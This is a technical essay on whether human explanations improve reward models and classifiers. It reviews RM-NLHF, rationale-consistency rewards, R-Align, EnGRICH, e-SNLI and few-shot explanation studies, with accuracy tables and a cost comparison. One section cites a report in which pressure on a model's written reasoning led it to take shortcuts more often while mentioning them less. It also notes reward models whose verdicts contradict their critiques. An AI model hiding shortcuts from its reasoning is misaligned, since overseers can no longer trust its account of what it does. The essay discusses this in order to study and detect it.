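P(A over B, reason) = P(A over B) × P(reason | A over B).

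Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a factor γ sets how much the reason counts:

loss = −log sigmoid(s(A) − s(B)) − γ log P(reason | A over B).

The method extends direct preference optimization, in which the score s(A) is β log(π(A)/π₀(A)). π(A) is the probability that the language model being trained gives to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary direct preference optimization.

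The second term can affect the scores only indirectly, through the network that computes both terms. In the earlier example with two weights, for accuracy and length, it would contain neither weight and so would change nothing. In a language model, learning to write "A has the right date" may make the network better at representing dates, and the first term can then use that representation. This uses the reason less directly than penalizing the weight on length does, but nobody has to list the features first.

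Just and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets and used GPT-4o to judge the resulting answers. On the first dataset, ordinary training leveled off at about 9,000 pairs, when the model beat its starting version around 60% of the time. Training with reasons reached that rate after 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%. In direct comparisons on both datasets, the model trained with reasons beat the one trained without them more than 60% of the time.

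Mistral itself wrote the reasons, and they contain no information about the rater beyond the label, so the gain must come from what a language model has already learned about good answers. Part of the gain may come from a single general lesson. Reasons that named broad qualities, such as clarity and conciseness, worked faster than reasons specific to the pair. After training with reasons on the first dataset, the model's answers were less than a fifth as long as the ordinary model's.

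The content of the reasons mattered. A model trained on shuffled reasons, each matched with the wrong pair, lost 99% of comparisons against the one trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed lost 87%. With the picture questions, by contrast, random regions had worked as well as the ones people marked.

The ordinary model lost only about 60% of its comparisons against the model with correct reasons, so shuffled reasons were probably much worse than none. But a network that learns to write irrelevant explanations may also learn to write irrelevant answers. The shuffling test is therefore better evidence that bad reasons do harm than that good ones teach the model about preferences. (The paper also derives an information-theoretic condition under which reasons reduce the number of pairs needed.)

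### Rewarding agreement with a person's reasons

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for making the same points as an annotator without copying the wording. A generative reward model writes several critiques of the same pair of responses, each ending in a verdict. A program gives each critique a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In label-only training, the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful comparison that reaches the right verdict.

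*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, or RM-NLHF (Wang et al., January 2026), found that 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts rested on flawed critiques, as did 44% of those from a small specialized reward model. Such cases were rare in math problems, where faulty reasoning seldom produces the right number.

RM-NLHF has a second language model, GPT-5-mini, extract the main points from the annotator's critique and from the model's. It then calculates an F-score for the overlap. A critique passes if the F-score is above 0.5, and the reward is:

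- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique doesn't pass
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique passes.

The annotator's critique matters because language models don't reliably judge other critiques without it for comparison. The researchers labeled 49 critiques as sound or flawed. GPT-5-mini agreed with their labels 49% of the time when it judged a critique directly, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with the annotator's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, agreement rose from 73% to 92%.

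A month later, Wang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team proposed a stricter rule based on what they call rationale consistency. The model lists its reasons in order of importance. An evaluating model matches them one to one with the annotator's separate points, so a vague reason can't earn credit for several points at once. For each reason that matches, the program calculates the share of reasons that match up to and including that one. It adds these shares and divides the sum by the number of points the annotator made. If the model's verdict is wrong, the result is set to 0.

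Suppose that an annotator made four points and the model gives five reasons, of which the first, second and fourth match. The shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.69. If the third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. The F-score is 0.67 in both cases, because three of the five reasons match and they cover three of the four points. With λ set to 1, the rewards are:

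| Matching reasons | Verdict | Label only | RM-NLHF | Rationale consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2nd and 4th | Right | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 3rd, 4th and 5th | Right | 1 | 2 | 0.36 |
| None | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1st, 2nd and 4th | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.26 |

If the model wrote these four critiques for one pair, label-only training would make the third more likely, because its reward is above average. RM-NLHF would make it slightly less likely. The Qwen team's rule would discourage it exactly as much as a critique with the wrong verdict.

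The rules also differ in how they treat a correct point that the annotator didn't mention. Suppose an annotator made two points, and a critique makes both of them plus five other true ones. Because only two of its seven points match, the critique gets an F-score of 0.44 and fails under RM-NLHF's rule. In the Qwen team's scoring, extra reasons don't lower the score if they come after the matching ones. Annotators must often leave true points out of justifications of 10 to 50 words, so here too, the absence of a point doesn't show that the annotator would reject it.

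### Results with human critiques

The Qwen team trained two models on HelpSteer3 pairs and changed only the reward. Accuracy on two tests of reward models was:

| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, label only | 83.6% | 70.0% | 76.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, with agreement | 86.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| 30 billion parameters, label only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
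| 30 billion parameters, with agreement | 87.1% | 82.0% | 84.6% |

Most of the gain was on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge and reasoning. The agreement reward also helped when the team used the larger reward model to train another language model, whose score on creative writing rose from 62% to 69%.

Label-only training made the critiques worse. The model recovered 21% of the annotators' points, down from 25% before training, while training with agreement raised the figure to 37%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with label-only training and fell to almost zero with agreement. Both models earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer watching only that reward would have missed the difference.

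The improvement in the critiques mostly didn't carry over to new material. On creative writing, where different annotators had given the reasons, training with the agreement reward raised the share of recovered points only from 24% to 25%. Label-only training lowered it to 17%, so the agreement reward mainly prevented a decline there.

The gains in RM-NLHF were smaller. Adding the agreement bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores average 63.4%.) The bonus also made words like "incorrect" and "unusable" more common in the critiques, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less common.

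Most of the 164,000 training pairs had no human critique, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus from the pairs that did. They kept updating this model during training, because its predictions got worse as the critiques changed. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed was simpler, but it did worse than using no critiques at all, which the researchers blame on the inconsistent rewards. A project that collects reasons for only some of its pairs may therefore do worse by using them than by leaving them out.

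### Reasons written by a stronger model

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference explanations for *R-Align*. For pairs with only a label, they gave Gemini the label and asked it to explain the preference. For HelpSteer3, they had it combine the annotators' comments into one explanation. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and another language model judges that the critique captures the core of the reference explanation, and 0 otherwise.

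The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks. "Mismatched" is the share of correct verdicts whose critiques did not match Gemini's explanation.

| Training | HelpSteer3: accuracy | Mismatched | RewardBench 2: accuracy | Mismatched | PPE: accuracy | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% | 65.2% | 36.9% |
| Label only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% | 65.7% | 45.7% |
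| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% | 65.7% | 26.9% |

The critiques improved on all three benchmarks, but accuracy rose clearly on only one. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Align changed accuracy by less than one point on each benchmark. Even so, language models trained with the R-Align reward models scored about two points higher, on average across eight tests, than those trained with the label-only reward models.

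Lai and colleagues argue that matching reasons are a better predictor than accuracy of how useful a reward model will be in training. They compared two reward models whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each benchmark. One gave mismatched critiques for 59% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3, and a language model trained with it got worse as its rewards rose. The other gave mismatched critiques for 40%, and the language model trained with it kept improving. Across all the reward models they tried, performance after training had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy and 0.95 with the share of verdicts that were right and had a matching reason. These correlations rest on only a handful of reward models, several of them trained by the same team from the same two base models.

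In these benchmarks, Gemini wrote the reference explanations and judged whether critiques matched them. Unsurprisingly, its own critiques had the fewest mismatches. The researchers acknowledge that requiring a strict match could penalize a valid reason that differs from the reference. They think this is rare, because other strong models usually agree with Gemini's explanations. But language models might agree because they share tendencies, so their agreement doesn't show that people would give the same explanations.

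Gemini's explanations, like the machine-written reasons in Just and colleagues' experiments, can teach a small model what a larger model treats as a good reason, but they can't teach it why a particular rater made their choice.

### EnGRICH and a controlled comparison

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared several of these methods on the same base models and introduced a new one. It used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came from HelpSteer3 and had human critiques.

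Their method trains a model to write a checklist for each pair, with the points that a good critique should cover. A strong language model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns the human critiques into checklists, and the checklist writer learns to produce similar ones from the pair alone. A verifier then marks each point as matched, missing or misstated in the reward model's critique. The score is

q = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × misstated).

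A critique that covers three of four points and omits the fourth scores 6/7 = 0.86. If it gets the fourth point wrong instead, it scores 6/8 = 0.75. A true point that isn't on the checklist doesn't lower the score. The reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

EnGRICH also uses the checklist when every critique of a pair ends in the wrong verdict. Those critiques all earn zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. EnGRICH then picks one of them, shows the model which checklist points the critique missed or misstated, and has the model try again without revealing the right verdict. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the failed one, and the model can learn from the pair. This retry uses the content of the reasons, whereas RM-NLHF and the Qwen team's method reduce them to a number.

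The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Method | Pairs used | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Label-only reinforcement learning | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
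| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitation again did poorly, but it had only a fifth of the pairs. RM-NLHF roughly tied with label-only training, and EnGRICH beat it by about three points on both models. The original RM-NLHF experiments used more data and base models that reason at length before answering, which may be why the bonus helped more there. Li and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals.

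The result for rationale consistency is hard to interpret because the method trained on 48,000 fewer pairs than label-only training. It needs a human critique for every pair, which limited it to 12,000 pairs, but it still tied with label-only training on the smaller model and came within a point on the larger one. Either the critiques made up for the missing labels or those labels added little. Label-only training on the same 12,000 pairs would distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include it. The Qwen team did make that kind of comparison, with larger models, and found a clear benefit.

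Li and colleagues also removed parts of EnGRICH to see what each contributed to the larger model. Without the agreement bonus, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 68.2%, and the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. Without the second attempts, accuracy was 69.3%. Freezing the checklist writer after it had learned from the human critiques caused the biggest drop, to 66.7%, which is slightly below label-only training.

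The checklist writer therefore had to keep learning while the reward model trained. On the 48,000 pairs without critiques, it received more reward when its checklists scored critiques with correct verdicts above critiques with wrong ones. EnGRICH's advantage may therefore come from better use of labels, with the human reasons contributing little. To test what the critiques added, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 labels and varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000. Accuracy and critique quality both rose with the number of critiques, so the critiques did help. Some of the gain may have come from Qwen3.7-Max, which interpreted every critique before the checklist writer learned from it.

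### Whether the verdict depends on the critique

A reward model may learn to write the critique an annotator would write and still choose an answer for another reason. Suppose it always chooses the longer answer. If the longer answer in a training pair is also the accurate one, the model can correctly describe the factual error in the shorter one and receive the full reward. On a new pair where the shorter answer is accurate, it might describe the error in the longer answer and choose that answer anyway.

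When the Qwen team rewarded matching reasons without rewarding the verdict, the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own critiques. The team therefore multiplies the reward for reasons by the reward for the verdict. This makes the critique and the verdict agree on the training pairs, but they could agree there without one causing the other.

RM-NLHF has the opposite safeguard, giving no credit for a good critique that reaches the wrong verdict. Without this rule, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the match with human critiques stopped improving or declined late in training. Both results suggest that reasons work better when they are added to the label than when they replace it.

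There is some reason to expect the critique to influence the verdict. To write that answer B has the wrong date, a model has to detect the error, and it then predicts the verdict from text that includes that statement. Better accuracy on benchmarks not used in training is also what one would expect if the critiques helped. Li and colleagues found that other language models improved their answers more when they revised them using EnGRICH's critiques. This shows that the critiques contain useful information, but other models could benefit from a critique even if the reward model ignored it when predicting the verdict.

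Direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning a less accurate account of the model's behavior. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small run that was not part of any production model, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

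If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have thought that training had reduced them.

A model can respond to pressure on its reasoning by leaving words out, but leaving words out can't earn it a reward for finding a specific error. The Google case is therefore not direct evidence against RM-NLHF or EnGRICH. It is closer to Dembinsky and colleagues' finding that heat maps became weaker evidence about a network once training had targeted them. Similarly, if training rewarded a model for matching an annotator's critique, a match is weaker evidence of how the model decides.

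Developers can test whether a model's verdict depends on its critique by replacing the critique with one that makes a good case for the other answer and seeing whether the verdict changes to match. They can also correct the error that the critique cites and ask for a new verdict, as in He and colleagues' tests.

It may also help to hide the model's reasoning from the scorer. Many reward models reason at length before they write a critique, and a developer could score only the critique. In a comparable run at Google, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before after its reasoning was hidden. This doesn't fully protect the reasoning, because RM-NLHF's training algorithm applies the same reward to every word of an output, including words the scorer didn't read.

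## Testing whether explanations improved the model

A model can become more accurate after training on explanations without learning anything from their content. Random regions helped models answer questions about pictures as much as the regions people marked, and in movie reviews, random sentences gave almost half the benefit of human highlights. Before crediting an improvement to people's reasons, researchers have to work out what the model could have learned from those reasons, then rule out other ways the explanations might have helped.

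### What a reason has to add

A reason can help only if it gives the learner information about the right labels that the learner couldn't get from the inputs alone. The usual measure of this is conditional mutual information:

I(label; reason | input) = H(label | input) − H(label | input, reason).

H is entropy, or average uncertainty. If one of two answers wins with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 when the outcome is certain.

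Just and colleagues calculate this for a simplified reason that supports either answer A or answer B. Suppose the answers are so close that raters choose each half the time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the reason supports the chosen answer 80% of the time, 0.72 bits remain, so the reason provides 0.28 bits. If it always supports the chosen answer, it provides the full bit.

By this measure, "A is better" is a perfect reason, although it only repeats the label. It would be very useful to a model that could read it before predicting, but nobody will have written reasons for the new pairs that the model has to judge. (The theorem in which Just and colleagues show that reasons reduce the number of pairs needed has the same limitation. It describes a model that sees the reason when it predicts, which their trained models don't.)

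A project should care about the labels of new pairs, and a reason can be informative about those without being informative about the label it came with. In the earlier example, the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, and the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are equally likely. The new pair sets a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one. If people name features according to Basu and colleagues' formula, the two kinds of reason compare as follows:

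| Reason | Information about the training pair's label | Information about the new pair's label |
|---|---|---|
| "A is better" | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| The tag "accuracy" | 0 | 0.11 bits |

All three sets of weights give the training label a probability of 0.88, so the tag can't change that probability. But the tag makes the weights (2, 0) more likely, which raises the short accurate answer's chance of winning the new pair from 0.50 to 0.69.

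### Explanations that give away the label

*e-SNLI*, the standard dataset of free-text explanations, shows how easily a restated label can be mistaken for a reason. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to explain about 570,000 examples of natural language inference. Workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the important words, and then wrote an explanation that used some of them. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" because holding a stick means using one's hands. As with the movie highlights, these explanations justify a label that somebody else chose.

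Some workers filled in a template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]." The researchers replaced 11% of the explanations for this reason, and about 10% of a sample of 1,000 were still wrong or incomplete.

A network given only the explanation, without either sentence, predicted the correct label 97% of the time. A model given the explanations during testing would therefore score very well, but only because a person had already done the labeling. When Camburu and colleagues instead trained a network to both predict labels and write explanations, its accuracy was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for a network trained on labels alone.

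Learning to explain evidently didn't make the network any better at labeling. It may have learned the two skills more or less separately. One might have expected an improvement, because explanations are much harder to fake than labels. A different network that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right by using cues in the wording, but only about 7 of its explanations were correct.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, try to measure what an explanation adds to an empty one. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the empty explanation is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. One model predicts the label from this sentence, and a second model also reads the real explanation. The score is

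log P(label | empty explanation, real explanation) − log P(label | empty explanation).

Two older measures, based on how much an explanation raises a model's accuracy, gave high scores to empty explanations, which this measure scores low by design. Oddly, its scores can be above zero only because the models use information imperfectly. The empty explanation already contains the answer, so a model that used it perfectly would gain no more information about the label from any other explanation. Chen and colleagues do intend to measure only the information that a particular kind of model can use, which is reasonable, since a reason that helps a small model may add nothing for a large one.

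### Student–teacher tests

A more direct approach is to give the learner explanations during training but not during testing. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) trains a student model to predict a teacher's labels, once with the teacher's explanations and once without. It measures the value of the explanations by how much they improve the student's predictions on new examples.

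To check that explanations couldn't pass this test just by giving away the label, the researchers marked the first tenth of the words in every review the teacher labeled positive, and the next tenth in every review it labeled negative. The position of these marks reveals the label perfectly but doesn't explain it. With 1,000 training reviews, a student whose attention followed these marks agreed with the teacher 82.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a student without explanations. When the researchers instead marked the words the teacher paid most attention to, agreement was 93.9%.

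They also used Zaidan and colleagues' movie reviews, with people as the teachers. One student's attention followed the highlights, while another learned to predict them as a second task.

| Training reviews | Labels only | Attention follows highlights | Highlights as a second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 84.0% | 82.5% |

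With supervised attention, training on 600 highlighted reviews worked about as well as training on 1,200 reviews with labels alone. Highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time for most of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, so at this scale it helped about as much as spending the same time labeling more reviews. The same highlights did not help the student that learned them as a second task. A failed test can therefore mean that the training method was wrong for the explanations, not that the explanations were bad. The content of the highlights did matter with supervised attention, since the student's accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the highlighted words (a correlation of −0.72).

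The same test on people was inconclusive. Thirty people read 40 reviews with a model's labels and highlights, then guessed the model's labels for 20 more. Those who had seen random highlights guessed 75% correctly, compared with 69% and 68% for those who had seen highlights from two real explanation methods. With ten people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Some people are also much better than others at explaining. In *CLUES* (2022), a benchmark for learning classifiers from explanations, the best teachers often classified examples almost perfectly, but their students did much worse on many tasks. Students who were given the worst teachers' explanations performed close to chance on most tasks. Being good at a task doesn't guarantee being good at explaining it, so a project could run a small test like this before hiring.

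### When retrieved explanations help

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three roles for explanations. As a *target*, an explanation is text the model learns to write, and none of the earlier studies they cite had improved accuracy this way. As a *prior*, it makes some models more likely than others before the labels are considered, for example through a penalty on irrelevant features. As an *input*, it is text the model reads when it makes a prediction.

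They favored inputs. To avoid asking people for explanations at test time, their system retrieves explanations that people wrote for similar training examples.

The first test used an artificial task that is hard to learn from labels. Each example is a list of 20 numbers, of which the first is an index, such as 962, and the second is 1 or 2. The explanation for index 962 contains the numbers 80, 40, 17 and 27. If the list's second number is 1, the label depends on whether the list has more 80s than 40s, and if it is 2, on whether there are more 17s than 27s. There were 500 indexes, each with its own four numbers and ten training examples.

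| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, labels only | 62% |
| 50,000 examples, labels only | 87% |
| 5,000 examples with explanations to retrieve | 98% |

So explanations can be far more useful than labels. Hase and Bansal then varied the task to find out what this depends on, and identified six conditions.

An explanation can improve the model only if it contains something the model can't easily infer from the input. When there were only a few indexes, each had hundreds or thousands of examples, so a model trained only on labels learned which numbers to count and did as well as a model given that information.

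The system also has to be able to find the right explanation, and that explanation has to apply to more than one example. Without the index in the list, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. When no index appeared twice, retrieval improved accuracy by only 4 points, or by 8 if neighboring indexes had similar numbers. During training, the classifier and the retrieval system also each have to work reasonably well before the other can learn from it.

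The remaining condition is that the model has to learn what the explanation means, and a spurious cue can interfere with this. In one experiment, Hase and Bansal gave the model explanations that contained only the relevant pair of numbers, but an irrelevant pair gave the same answer in every training example. On new examples, where the two pairs often disagreed, accuracy was about 75%, which is what a model would get by relying on both. Because the pairs always agreed in training, the model could label every training example correctly without learning what the explanations meant.

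The same problem arises with accuracy and length in a reward model. If the better answer is always the longer one, a model that is merely given "it was accurate" as input with each pair can predict the preferences from length alone and ignore the explanation. A penalty on the length weight avoids this because the developer has already interpreted the explanation and built that interpretation into the loss.

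Retrieval produced no significant improvement on three real datasets (e-SNLI, TACRED, and SemEval, which is similar to TACRED). The changes in accuracy ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points. Doubling the number of labeled TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000, without explanations, raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

Hase and Bansal could not tell which of their conditions had failed. For TACRED, the number of labels alone may explain the result. The NExT system did well on that dataset with 170 explanations, but about 2,500 labels were enough to match it. Hase and Bansal used 169 explanations and at least 5,000 labels, so the explanations probably had little to add.

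### Explanations in prompts

A language model can also learn from explanations without training if its prompt includes a few solved examples with the reasons for their answers. Several groups tried this in 2022, including Lampinen and colleagues. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested it on four language models and found that the benefit depended heavily on the model and the task. The table gives accuracy for two of the models, both from OpenAI.

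| Model and task | No explanations | Explanation, then answer | Answer, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, artificial puzzles | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| InstructGPT, questions about several passages | 53.2% | 58.2% | 51.5% |
| InstructGPT, e-SNLI | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002, artificial puzzles | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| text-davinci-002, questions about several passages | 77.7% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
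| text-davinci-002, e-SNLI | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

In the last column, the model answers before it explains, so its own explanation can't affect the answer and any improvement must come from the explanations in the prompt. Only text-davinci-002 on the puzzles shows a clear improvement there. Most of the other gains appear only when the model explains first, so they may come from working through the problem before answering.

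Newer models seem to need such examples less. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models math problems with either worked solutions to similar problems or just an instruction to reason step by step. Qwen2.5 models generally did as well or better with just the instruction. Replacing half the text of the worked solutions with "XXX" usually made little difference. An older model, LLaMA-2 7B, still benefited from the examples.

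Part of the apparent benefit of worked solutions came from a grading error. A common grading program took the last number in a response as the answer, but models given no worked solutions often put their answer in a box and then kept writing. Models given worked solutions learned to finish with the answer. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed answer, the models without worked solutions scored highest.

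In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model instead of prompting it. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on 18 tasks, with and without explanations written by GPT-3.5. The explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four sets of math problems, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Harder tasks tended to benefit more. Here too, a model trained on explanations writes one before it answers, so the gain in math may come largely from calculating in steps.

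Explanations also changed how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. On the five tasks where they improved this match most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 51 points after label-only training and 6 points after training with explanations. A project that plans to act on a model's confidence should measure this gap too.

Hase and Bansal had expected that as models learned more, people would have less to teach them, but the models would also get better at using what people told them. The math results fit the first of these trends. Preferences may be an exception, because even a very capable model can't tell from two answers what a particular rater wanted. Two studies in 2026, one by Wang and colleagues of the Qwen team and the other by Li and colleagues, found that human critiques still improved reward models. Imitating the explanations in HelpSteer2, however,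 had made a reward model worse. These reward models were much smaller than the leading language models of the time, so larger ones might have less to gain.

### Which comparisons to run

The table lists five comparisons and what each one rules out if the model trained on explanations does better.

| Comparison | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Labels only, on the same examples | The examples and labels were enough by themselves |
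| Explanations shuffled between examples | Any text of that kind would have helped |
| Machine-written explanations | A language model could have supplied the same reasons |
| More labels for the same annotation time | Labels would have been a better purchase |
| Test pairs with the cue reversed | The model only got better at using the cue |

The labels-only baseline has two sensible versions, because asking for a reason can change the label. Training on the labels that came with the explanations isolates the effect of the explanations as training data. Training on labels from people who never had to explain shows what the project would have had without asking for explanations. The difference between these two models measures the effect of asking, which could be large, since McDonnell and colleagues found that requiring an excerpt made labels much more accurate. All versions should get the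 same effort in choosing settings, and the grading should not depend on the format of the output.

**Shuffled explanations.** If an explanation praising answer A is moved to a pair that B won, it is irrelevant and also contradicts the label, so it is better to shuffle only among pairs with the same winning position. The model trained on shuffled explanations should also be compared directly with the label-only model, which Just and colleagues didn't do. If shuffled explanations beat labels alone, the extra text helps regardless of its content. For highlights, the equivalent control is random highlights of the same length.

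**Machine-written explanations.** A language model should see the pair and the label and write an explanation about as long as the human ones. If its explanations work as well, they are the obvious choice, as OpinionFinder's automatic highlights were for movie reviews. A tie wouldn't prove that the human reasons contained no useful information, because a strong language model may add knowledge that the raters lacked. Human reasons are most likely to help more than machine-written ones when raters disagree, so the test should include new choices by the same raters.

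Pairs with reversed cues belong in the test, and a project shouldn't use them to choose settings. If it needs reversed pairs for that, it should set aside a separate group. Whether experts or the raters should label these pairs depends on what the model is meant to predict.

### The same money spent on labels

Suppose a project has $4,000 for annotation and pays raters $24 an hour. A label takes a minute and costs $0.40. A label with a written reason takes two and a half minutes and costs $1.00. The project can therefore buy 4,000 pairs with reasons or 10,000 pairs without. These invented results show how the comparison might turn out:

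| Training data | Cost | Ordinary test pairs | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 labels | $1,600 | 70.0% | 52% |
| 4,000 labels, shuffled reasons | $4,000 | 69.5% | 52% |
| 4,000 labels, machine-written reasons | $1,640 | 71.5% | 55% |
| 4,000 labels, human reasons | $4,000 | 72.5% | 61% |
| 10,000 labels | $4,000 | 74.0% | 54% |

Human reasons raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Their content mattered, since shuffled reasons didn't help. But machine-written reasons provided 1.5 of those points for $40, and spending the whole budget on labels would have raised accuracy by 4 points. A paper that reported only the first and fourth rows would be correct about the 2.5-point gain but would omit these comparisons.

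If each doubling of the labels adds the same number of percentage points, training on labels alone would need about 7,100 labels to reach 72.5%. The 4,000 reasons would then have helped as much as about 3,100 extra labels, or 0.78 labels per reason. A reason takes 90 seconds to write, but it would have to take less than about 46 seconds for collecting reasons to be a better use of time than collecting more labels.

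The last column could reverse the decision. More labels from the same source barely help when the cue is reversed, while the reasons add 9 points. If a share s of the pairs that the model will judge in use are like the reversed ones, the reasons are the better purchase when

72.5(1 − s) + 61s > 74(1 − s) + 54s,

which is true when s is above about 18%.

This comparison still slightly understates what labels can do, because people who know about the cue can choose which pairs to label. They could spend part of the money on pairs that set short accurate answers against long inaccurate ones, and those labels might improve the result in the last column more than the reasons did. Reasons have a clearer advantage when nobody knows the cue in advance.

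The test also has to be large enough to rank the options. Suppose that on 12% of test pairs, one of two models is right and the other is wrong. The 95% margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is then about 1 point with 5,000 test pairs and 3 points with 500. With 500 pairs, it would be impossible to tell whether training on the human reasons had produced a more accurate model than training on the 4,000 labels, or a less accurate one than training on the 10,000. This margin doesn't include differences between training runs, so each model needs to be trained several times from different random starts.

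Finally, the project could collect reasons for only some pairs. For the same $4,000, it could label 7,000 pairs and collect reasons for 2,000 of them. In Zaidan and colleagues' experiment, highlighting half of 800 reviews gave almost all the benefit of highlighting every one, so this mixture could work better than collecting reasons for every pair or for none.
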